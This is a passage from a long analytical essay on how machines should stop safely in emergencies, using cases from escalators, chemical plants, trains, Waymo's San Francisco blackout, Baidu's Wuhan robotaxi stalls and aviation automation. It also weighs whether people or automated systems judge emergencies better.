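When a person's clothing catches in an escalator, anyone nearby can see it, and pressing the red button nearly always helps, but the abrupt stop can injure other riders. For ordinary halts, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop", which brings the steps to rest within 60 inches, or about a metre and a half. From a typical speed of half a metre per second, that takes about six seconds. The slower stop is gentler on people standing on the steps, but if somebody's scarf is caught, the steps keep pulling on it for those six seconds.

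The authority at first did not publicise its stop buttons, because it feared that pranksters would use them and make people fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. After the escalator death near Boston, according to Perez, the local transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One case can't prove that the campaign worked, but its aim was clearly right, since stopping an escalator sooner is almost always safer.

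### Bringing down a chemical plant

Stopping a chemical plant can be dangerous because the running equipment keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals under control. For example, two liquids may react in a tank and give off heat. One pump feeds in the liquids, another circulates cooling water, and a stirrer keeps the mixture even. If someone cuts the power to everything, the feed stops, which helps. But the cooling and stirring also stop, while the liquids already in the tank keep reacting. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction.

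Suppose the uncooled tank warms by 1°C a minute at first, and the reaction doubles in speed with every 10°C rise. The first ten degrees take about seven minutes, the next ten less than four, and the ten after that less than two. The person who cut the power would see nothing alarming for the first few minutes. But unless the chemicals run out first, the liquid eventually boils and the pressure rises until a relief valve opens or the tank bursts.

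Plants therefore have a safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, a controller that compares their readings with set limits, and shutdown valves. If the temperature in this tank passed its limit, the system would first close the feed valves so that no fresh chemicals added to the heat. The cooling water and the stirrer would keep running, on backup power if necessary, until the mixture was cool. Operators would wait until then to release the remaining pressure and switch off the pumps.

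When a system is dangerous to stop, engineers commonly make it fail-safe against a loss of power or signal. In a blackout, for example, one spring might close a plant's feed valve while another opened a valve to let in cooling water from a raised tank, which would start the shutdown in the right order. If the plant lacked these springs, a person who pulled the main switch would start the shutdown in the wrong order.

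An automatic shutdown is one of several layers of protection. Operators can respond to an alarm before the shutdown activates, and relief valves and physical containment limit the damage if it fails. But every active layer depends on a correct signal. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, high-pressure alarms began sounding at 2:51 a.m., and the operators attributed them to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

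The safety controllers are also computers, so attackers can reprogram them. Investigators found malware designed to do this in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, but only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown.

Stopping a workplace can take skilled work, and American law allows for this. When a federal court halts an operation because of an imminent danger, it cannot bar the people needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner". So a few trained operators may have to stay behind during an evacuation. If the emergency is elsewhere on the site and the process is stable, leaving it running for an hour may be safer than having those operators rush the shutdown.

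### A fire on a train in a tunnel

Railway signals let only one train at a time onto each stretch of track, so when one train halts, the trains behind it soon have to halt too. Before radio, the greater danger was that the next train would run into the stationary one. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, clipping small explosive charges to the rail. An approaching train would set off the charges, and its driver had to stop. The guard's walk would take at least 15 minutes at three miles an hour. A modern crew can instead clip a wire across the rails, which sets the signals protecting that stretch to danger.

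A train that catches fire in a tunnel may be safer if it keeps moving. Suppose the next platform is 600 metres ahead. At ten metres per second, the train gets there in a minute. If it stops, several hundred people have to climb down in the smoke, keep clear of any live rails and walk. At one metre per second, the walk alone takes ten minutes. Firefighters also have to come in through the tunnel, and the smoke has less room to disperse than it would in the open. Stopping is better if the train can't reach the platform, perhaps because the fire has damaged its motors, or if the platform is also on fire.

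The same reasoning applies to passenger alarms on modern trains. Using the alarm at a platform applies the brakes and keeps the train there, but between stations the train keeps going while the driver decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform. This also limits the harm from misuse. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, recorded 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or almost 19 minutes each.

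The drawback is that passengers can't tell whether the driver has overridden the alarm or never received it. In August 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers used the alarm, noticed little or no response, saw no staff and could not open the doors. About thirteen, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, as Perez points out, but nobody told the passengers that it had.

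Much the same happened at Clapham Common in May 2023, when a train stopped with two of its six carriages in the tunnel. About 100 of an estimated 500 passengers let themselves out. Investigators thought a failure to apply the lessons of Holland Park might have contributed. In both cases, the railway treated a stopped train as safe without accounting for what frightened passengers do when nobody tells them anything.

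### A parked train rolls away

A safe state also has to last. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure.

Later that night, the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, in keeping with railway instructions. No other locomotive was running, so the air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

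The firefighters had done everything right by the usual standards of an emergency stop, cutting off the energy to a stationary machine that was on fire. The running engine looked like the hazard, but it was also performing a protective routine that they could not see. The Canadian regulator afterwards concentrated on how crews leave a stopped train. Among other measures, it banned leaving a locomotive unattended on main track while coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

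### San Francisco in the dark

Robotaxis normally stop when they are in serious doubt, which seems sensible for a car. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out over a wide area. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

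Sometimes, however, a car first requests confirmation from the company's remote staff and waits for an answer. The staff give advice but do not drive the car, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that the cars had no notable difficulty during the first hours of the blackout. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their normal volume and answers slowed, leaving some cars stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and directed its cars to park or return to the depot.

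A modest increase in requests can cause a long queue. Suppose ten remote assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so they answer 20 a minute. At 18 requests a minute, most cars wait a few seconds. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. If requests then fall to ten a minute, the queue still takes half an hour to clear. A real queue would grow more slowly, because waiting cars send no new requests, but it could be worse if the software handled the backlog badly. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 vehicles across the United States.

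San Francisco published its own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines these records with Waymo's figures.

| What happened on 20 December | Figure |
|---|---|
| Waymo vehicles in the blackout area at some point, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 |
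| Stops of two minutes or more by those vehicles | 1,593 |
| Separate robotaxi incidents reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42, against six on the previous Saturday |
| Incidents in which a Waymo car blocked public transport | Seven, including one delay of 41 minutes |
| Dispatchers' calls to Waymo's emergency hotline | 31, lasting 2 hours 36 minutes in all |
| Fire department responses that the cars obstructed | Three, including an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes |

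Robotaxis stopped more than 1,500 times during the blackout, a figure that some accounts give as the number of stalled cars. Each car in the area stopped about twice on average. Waymo says that some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams, and that over 96 per cent of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo's representatives declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026 how long the cars had blocked traffic.

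People had to retrieve most of the remaining cars, including some that had already parked out of the way. The SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that police, firefighters or other first responders made two. City records show first responders moving robotaxis in at least four incidents, so Waymo probably doesn't know about all of them.

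The first of the three obstructed emergency responses was at the burning substation, where firefighters arrived at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. Later, a stationary car held up an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Soon after 5:30 p.m., another car blocked a street near a building fire and stopped a fire crew from getting through. A dispatcher who called Waymo to have it moved was still on hold ten minutes later. The surge in requests after 5 p.m. may explain the two later cases, but not the one at 2:20 p.m.

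SFMTA says its staff were too busy to write everything down, so the true number of incidents was probably higher. It also says the effect of the robotaxis is hard to separate from that of the blackout, which jammed the streets by itself. Dispatchers received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day, and most of those calls were unrelated to robotaxis.

### What Waymo changed

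Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo's explanation broadly fits this view. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company told the hearing that it had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

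Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that the cars need fewer confirmations. The company says it has improved staffing for major incidents, but it would not tell the hearing how many people it had added.

Fewer confirmations should mean fewer stalled cars, but they may also mean more bad crossings. Suppose the cars asked for confirmation at a fifth of 7,000 dark signals, and the assistants refused one request in a hundred. Without the requests, the cars would make 14 crossings that a person would have prevented. If the assistants almost never refused, removing the requests would add very few bad crossings. Waymo's filing gives neither the number of requests nor the refusal rate, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the reduction in stalled cars was worth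 any increase in bad crossings.

### Wuhan stops too

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, reportedly stopped in live traffic in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu says that some passengers had to wait for police or company staff, and that police reported no injuries. ETNews (2026), a South Korean newspaper, mentions reports of rear-end collisions and of emergency-call functions failing in some cars.

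FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) includes the account of a passenger who had better luck. The screen advised staying in the car with the seat belt fastened and promised help in about five minutes. After ten minutes without help, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service and got out through a door that opened normally. Getting out is reasonable on an ordinary street. On an elevated road, a passenger who stays in the car risks being hit from behind, and one who leaves has to walk beside moving traffic.

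The cause has still not been publicly established. Police initially called the problem a probable system fault, and on 2 April a city transport official promised that the findings of an investigation would be made public. FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary, says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and stopped as a precaution. That explanation would fit the pattern of the stops, but the article gives no source for it.

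Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Regulators also stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles throughout China, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to more cities. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) says the pause was at least the second that regulators had imposed after a Baidu-related incident.

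The freeze lasted several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported in July that China was authorising robotaxis again. Apollo Go cars reappeared in Wuhan in August, mainly in outlying districts with simpler roads.

China also published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving that month. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) says the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires simulation, field and road tests. According to 凤凰网, the draft required a car to rely on its on-board system whenever communications or remote assistance failed. If the final version keeps that rule, it will address the weakness that Waymo's cars showed in San Francisco, whether or not the same weakness caused the stop in Wuhan.

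### One safe stop, made by hundreds

When a self-driving car can't continue a trip, it enters what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". In practice, this can mean standing still in a traffic lane. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard, and that a car should not count as Level 4, the category for cars that can deal with their own failures, if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

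For one car on a quiet street, stopping in the lane may still be the best choice. A stationary car can't hit anything, and other drivers can usually go round it. Stopping becomes a problem when many cars do it at once, which is likely because they share software, communications and remote staff. If each of 800 cars independently had a one in 1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment, there would usually be one stuck car or none, and practically never a hundred. But a blackout or a lost connection can stop a hundred at once because it affects all the cars.

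As more cars stall, each one also becomes harder to get round. Suppose an ambulance's route passes through 20 of a city's 2,000 junctions, and its only alternative route passes through 20 others. If each stalled car blocks one junction at random, the chances of a blockage are as follows.

| Stalled cars | Main route blocked | Both routes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 15% |
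| 200 | 87% | 75% |

Increasing the number of stalled cars fivefold, from ten to 50, makes it more than 18 times as likely that both routes are blocked. An ambulance can often squeeze past a single car, so the example exaggerates the danger in that respect. But it also understates the danger, because real cars do not stall at random. In San Francisco they stalled where the lights were out, on streets where people were also stuck in lifts and alarms were going off.

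Robotaxis can also trap each other. Smith noticed this in pictures of the San Francisco jams, and suggests that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move. That is difficult if the assistance system handles each car separately. A railway controller has to consider the trains behind a stopped train, because the signals will stop them too.

A single button that stops a whole fleet would be useful if the cars were hitting people, but during the blackout it would have made things worse. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo to get its cars "off the road", which required them to keep driving until they found somewhere to park. A fleet also needs enough places to go. Waymo had begun returning cars to its depots at about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities.

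### How to test a safe state

Whether a halted machine is safe depends on where it is, what it is carrying and how many others have halted with it. Its operators can find out by testing its safe state in each of those conditions, though few seem to have done so thoroughly.

To test where stopping is safe, a robotaxi company could pick random points along its routes, including bridges and the streets outside fire stations, and check what a car does there if it suddenly has to stop. Stopping at the kerb might pass the test almost everywhere, but stopping in the lane would fail it on an elevated road. A railway could run the same test with a train halfway between stations.

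The danger of cutting a machine's power depends on its load. A tank of cold water can lose power without consequences, but a tank in the middle of a reaction may become dangerous within minutes. The test should therefore cut the power under the worst load the machine is likely to carry, and continue until help could realistically arrive. For the oil train above Lac-Mégantic, this would have meant switching off every locomotive and seeing whether the hand brakes held until morning. For a passenger train, it would mean a drill with a full carriage, closed doors and no announcement.

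Fleet size is the hardest condition to test, since nobody can stall 800 cars in a working city. A company could disconnect ten cars from remote assistance on a closed course, compare the result with a computer simulation, and correct the simulation before using it to model 800. Testing ten cars alone would reveal little, because they would never produce a long queue or block every detour.

SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each fleet, and joint exercises on paper and, where a city asks for them, on the road. Waymo told the regulator that the current rule-making did not need to address any safety issue from the blackout, because the company had already identified improvements. But those improvements mostly concern dark traffic lights. San Francisco is also preparing for a major earthquake, which could cut communications as well as power. Smith points out that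 the cars would then get no remote assistance.

The most informative test would therefore be to cut the connection without warning and count how many cars moved out of the traffic lane by themselves within, say, two minutes. A good result would apply only to the roads and fleet size tested, so a company that wanted to double its fleet would have to repeat the test.

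## Whether people or machines judge better in an emergency

A machine with a well-tested safe state still depends on a person or software to decide when to enter it. People who distrust human judgement cite Three Mile Island, while those who distrust automation cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Both are fair examples, but the operators in the first case and the software in the second were acting on misleading information, which makes it harder to tell how good their judgement was.

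### Operators who turned down the cooling

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the control rods dropped within seconds. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

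About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency cooling pumps. Less than three minutes later, the operators switched off one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. The water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill completely because the pressure would then be hard to control. They concluded from the rising level that the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water through the valve on top of the tank.

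The control panel misled the operators. A light went out when the signal to close the valve was sent, but nothing on the panel showed whether the valve had closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which might have revealed the leak, but the valve had leaked slightly for some time and the operators were used to high readings there. More than a hundred alarms were also going off. Nobody closed the backup valve until 6:22 a.m., and about half the core melted.

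The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The commission also blamed poor training and unclear procedures. The automatic controls had responded only to low pressure, which was the right measurement. The operators could see the low pressure too, but they gave more weight to the water level, so they judged worse than the machine, even allowing for the misleading light.

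### Two plans for avoiding a collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching the same point over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and advises pilots to climb or descend. Inagaki explains that the units on the two aircraft coordinate their advice, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves and should respond within five seconds.

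A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds afterwards, TCAS advised them to climb. One of the co-pilots pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated the order, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advice and descended too. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

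The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the system that warned of conflicts. The controller did not know that TCAS had advised the Boeing to descend, because the crew could report this only seconds before the collision.

German investigators listed the Tupolev crew's decision and the controller's late instruction among the immediate causes. They also found that the international rules and the manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, which left the crew a few seconds to decide for themselves whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The year before, another crew over Japan had followed a controller's mistaken order against TCAS advice and narrowly missed another aircraft.

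The collision is weaker evidence for TCAS's superior judgement than it first appears. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The controller's plan would therefore probably have worked if both crews had followed it. The TCAS plan would have worked too. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

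### Software that overruled two crews

The two 737 MAX accidents killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to lower the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

On the Lion Air aircraft, a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times with switches on the control wheel. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea. According to Indonesian investigators, the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS, and Boeing had assumed that a crew would respond correctly to such a fault within seconds.

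The Ethiopian crew had more guidance, because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. When a sensor failed just after take-off, they followed Boeing's instructions and switched off the electric motor that moved the tail. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that moved the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that it had played a central part, but objected that the final report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power.

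Each aircraft had a second sensor that was working properly, but MCAS did not check it. The pilots could see that the captain's and first officer's instruments disagreed and that the nose was dropping when it shouldn't. They were right to resist the movement, although the Lion Air crew did not know what was causing it.

Another Lion Air crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They had a third pilot with them in the cockpit, and took more than three minutes to work out that they should switch off the motor. They then flew on to Jakarta by hand. People could therefore overcome this fault if they had enough time and found the right switch.

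### When the same bad information misleads both

Sometimes people and machines both misjudge the situation. Inagaki describes the crash of an Airbus A330 during a test flight at Toulouse in 1994. Six seconds after take-off, the crew engaged the autopilot, which was set to level off at 2,000 feet. The autopilot calculated a path while both engines were working and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute. Two seconds later, the crew cut one engine to idle to simulate a failure, which reduced the possible climb rate to 2,000 feet a minute.

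At the same moment, the autopilot changed to a mode that had no limit on how far it could raise the nose. It kept steering toward the original path, which was based on an out-of-date calculation, and the nose rose to 31.6 degrees. The pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they didn't notice the mode change or know what the autopilot was doing. By the time the captain disconnected it, it was too late to recover.

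A second judge is much less useful if it relies on the same information as the first. Suppose a faulty gauge misleads both an operator and a computer in 5 per cent of emergencies, and in the rest each independently makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time. Each is then wrong in just under 10 per cent of all emergencies. Because they share the gauge, both are wrong in about one emergency in 19, compared with about one in 100 if all their mistakes were independent.

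When a gauge misleads both the person and the machine, a second gauge would help, but changing who has final authority would not. Regulators and manufacturers took this approach after two of the disasters. American regulators required nuclear plants to install a direct indication of whether the relief valve was open, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors.

Investigators must also decide whether to count an accident as a human or a machine error. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a warning that relying too much on the autopilot and losing hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into the ground. If a pilot who has flown mostly on autopilot handles the aircraft badly, an investigator could reasonably blame the pilot, the automation or the training.

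### What accident reports leave out

Even a complete set of accident reports would not show whether people or machines judge better, because it would leave out the emergencies that ended well. Suppose machines have authority in 10,000 emergencies and mishandle ten of them, while people have authority in 100 and mishandle five. The reports will contain twice as many failures by machines, although the failure rate for people was 50 times as high.

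The first Lion Air crew's success would probably have attracted little attention if the next flight had not crashed. The captain's written report did not mention that the crew had switched off the motor, and the aircraft went back into service. Something similar happened before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. But that reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the plant escaped serious damage. No clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

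The same limitation applies to using the escalator death near Boston as evidence about bystanders, because people who step in rarely make the news. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts, though a fight differs from a person caught in a machine.

A fair comparison of people and machines has to include the emergencies each handled well, because leaving out successes can make either look worse. A pilot who notices that the autopilot is in the wrong mode and corrects it may never tell anyone, but a computer that moves an aircraft away from danger leaves a record, and its manufacturer has a reason to publicise the event.

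### Fighters that pulled themselves up

Auto-GCAS, the system that pulls fighters out of dives, has the best-known record of a machine succeeding in emergencies. In *Software Saves Lives*, Cremedas (2022) quotes the head of aviation safety at the US Air Force Safety Center as saying that 15 people are alive because of the system, which is the centre's most recent count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm gave a lower figure on 2 December 2026 while announcing that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). An earlier count comes from AFRL, the Air Force research laboratory that helped develop the system.

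| Count | Date | Aircraft saved | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRL | After a rescue in July 2020 | 10 F-16s | 11 |
| Air Force Safety Center | November 2022 | 11 F-16s and 3 F-22s | 15 |
| Lockheed Martin | Repeated in December 2026 | 12 F-16s | 13 |

The company's later figure is lower mainly because it covers only F-16s. The two organisations also disagree about what counts as a rescue. The Safety Center includes all three F-22 incidents, but Cremedas says Lockheed Martin considered only one of them definite. The company's count may also be out of date, since an undated page on its website gives the same number.

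According to AFRL, flying into the ground had caused roughly half of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, another AFRL page, says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these fatal crashes. Many pilots who once disliked the idea of a computer flying their aircraft now ask when they will get the system.

But the count is poor evidence about judgement in general. In one case that Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot lost consciousness in a high-speed turn. The system began rolling the wings level, and the student then woke and pulled up harder. This case doesn't show that the computer had better judgement, because the pilot was unconscious when it acted. A fairer comparison would be with pilots who were awake but disoriented, or too absorbed in a target to notice the ground, but the totals do not separate those cases.

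Nobody counts the far more numerous times that pilots saw the ground and pulled up before the system had to act. These totals also leave out needless pull-ups, although Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists a requirement that the system activate only when it has to prevent a crash. A needless pull-up is usually much less harmful than a failure to pull up when necessary, which makes this task well suited to automation.

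### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Studying routine flights is one way to avoid the problem, because airlines can count all of them. *Unstabilised approaches* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator BAZL, explains that an approach to land is unstable if it fails to meet set criteria, such as those for speed, height, descent rate and alignment with the runway. Airline policy normally then requires the crew to abandon the landing and go around.

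Crews rarely abandon an unstable landing approach. About 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and only around 3 per cent of those end in a go-around, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). In 10,000 approaches, then, about 400 are unstable, and crews abandon about 12 of them.

A crew that breaks the go-around rule may still have made a sensible choice, for example by landing slightly fast on a long, dry runway. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) found that pilots consider the criteria unrealistic, and its analysis suggested that existing guidance may encourage go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. A computer could certainly apply the rule more consistently, but the 97 per cent figure does not show that human judgement is wrong that often or that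 a computer should decide.

Going around has risks of its own. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. If that rate held, a computer that enforced the rule on all 400 unstable approaches would produce about 40 such outcomes, compared with one at present. Enforcing the rule would be worthwhile only if the 388 extra go-arounds prevented greater harm on landing. Blajev and Curtis agree that a crew should go around only when landing is riskier.

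By one estimate, deciding to go around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents. The figure appears to come from multiplying the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, about 65 per cent, by the share of cases of aircraft running off the runway that a go-around could have prevented, 83 per cent. That calculation is valid only if other approach and landing accidents are just as preventable. Slightly more than half of the landings that ended off the runway followed a fully stable approach, so always obeying the rule on unstable approaches would not have prevented them.

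The pilots' record is still not good. AIN (2026) reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has seen a worrying trend in its own data and warns that crews may take each uneventful landing as proof that they had enough margin. Blajev and Curtis also found that pilots had little awareness of the risks. They say the most effective single measure could be an automatic alert that tells the crew when an approach is unstable. The pilots would still decide whether to land, but the alert would make it harder for them to continue without consciously deciding.

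### Two pilots who let the aircraft land itself

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. An automatic emergency descent began, and then Garmin Autoland, a system that chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft, took over. It broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, but AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was. The aircraft landed safely near Denver, in the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency.

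The pilots had put on their oxygen masks and could have cancelled Autoland at any time. According to the aircraft operator's statement, published in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, they left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, didn't know why the cabin pressure had failed, and couldn't keep the parts of Autoland they wanted while taking over the rest. The operator says they watched the system and were ready to take control if it malfunctioned.

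This was a human judgement about when to trust a machine, and it turned out well. The safe landing doesn't show that Autoland flew better than the pilots would have, since two trained people with oxygen might have landed just as safely. As of October 2026, this was still the only recorded activation, although more than 2,500 aircraft had the system (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). Pilots of some of those aircraft have presumably handled other emergencies manually, but nobody has compared their results with this one.

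The pilots may also have known less about Autoland than they needed to. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, reports that the system cannot perform a go-around and that the flight manual supplement does not mention this. If a vehicle had been on the runway, the pilots would have had to see it, cancel Autoland and climb away by hand in the last few seconds. Autoland also restricted them to the emergency radio frequency.

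These limits matter less if the pilots are unconscious, the situation Garmin and the US aviation regulator had in mind. A Garmin executive told The Air Current that a flight without a working crew has little chance of ending well. For this reason, regulators accepted a lower standard of reliability than they require for airliners' automatic landing systems. Autoland had to be much better than having no working pilot, but nobody had to show that it was better than two alert pilots. The flight manual limits its use to emergencies in which a pilot is incapacitated, though a captain may depart from any rule to the extent an emergency requires.

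### A fair comparison

To find out whether people or machines judge better, researchers would have to give both the same emergencies, with the same readings and the same time to respond. Some readings should be false, and some alarms should need no action. The researchers should record how often each missed a real danger, how often each intervened needlessly, and how often both were wrong about the same case, since that determines how useful one is as a check on the other.

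If the test did not count needless interventions, it would favour whichever side intervened more. For example, a machine that ordered a go-around on every approach would never miss an unstable one. Operators would also need to weigh missed and needless interventions by the harm each causes, as in the earlier calculation about automatic braking.

The time limit could easily change whether people or machines judge better. According to Inagaki, TCAS advice typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before two aircraft are closest, and an urgent ground warning typically comes 20 to 30 seconds before a possible crash. A collision warning in a car may leave only a few seconds. The Lion Air crew who took more than three minutes to find the right switch would pass a five-minute test but fail a 30-second one. A result from a control room, where operators may have half an hour, would therefore be weak evidence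 about a cockpit.

The test would also have to be large. If people mishandled one emergency in 100 and the machine one in 200, researchers would need about 4,700 emergencies handled by people and another 4,700 handled by the machine to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Inagaki's heating-plant experiment compared people and a computer on the same faults, but with only 30 students. Airlines already send their pilots to simulators regularly and could pool the results. But pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they would probably do better there than on a quiet flight at the end of a long day.

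Unstable approaches would be a good place to begin comparing the judgment of people and machines. Airliners record their speed, height and position on every flight, so a computer could judge, without controlling the aircraft, whether each approach should continue. Researchers could compare its decisions with the crews' and with the outcomes, including the thousands of landings that went well. They would still not know what would have happened if the crew had made the other choice. To study that, they could recreate a sample of the approaches in a simulator and try both choices.

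Hazards that nobody has foreseen are harder to include in a test, and they are the main reason Billings wanted pilots in command. A separate team could invent faults and keep them secret from the software's designers and the crews. It could take faults from old accidents, such as a valve that reports the wrong position or two sensors that freeze together, and combine them in new ways. The results would only show how crews and software handle surprises that other people can think of, but that is still better evidence than a list of crashes.

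## Whose order counts, and whether it reaches the machine

A person's good judgement is of little use in an emergency if the machine doesn't receive or obey their orders. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on two North Sea oil platforms could see a third burning, but their platforms kept pumping oil into the pipeline system all three shared.

### Platforms that kept pumping

Gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a platform run by Occidental Petroleum, at about 10 p.m. Pipelines connected it to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. The explosion started an oil fire, and about twenty minutes later the heat burst the high-pressure pipeline that brought gas from Tartan. The disaster killed 167 people.

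Claymore kept producing oil for about an hour after the first explosion, and Tartan was also slow to stop. Pressure from their production could push oil in the shared pipeline back towards the fire. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that nobody seemed to have prepared the senior staff of either platform for this type of emergency.

A lack of authority explains part of the delay. Each platform's manager was responsible for its safety and could have ordered it to shut down. But Claymore's operations superintendent, who urged the manager there to stop, could not overrule him, and nobody on Piper could control Claymore's pumps.

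The managers also lacked information. The explosion wrecked Piper's control room, and the radio operator soon had to leave, so nobody on Piper could describe the damage or ask the other platforms to stop. From a distance, a manager could see flames but not whether Piper's valves had closed.

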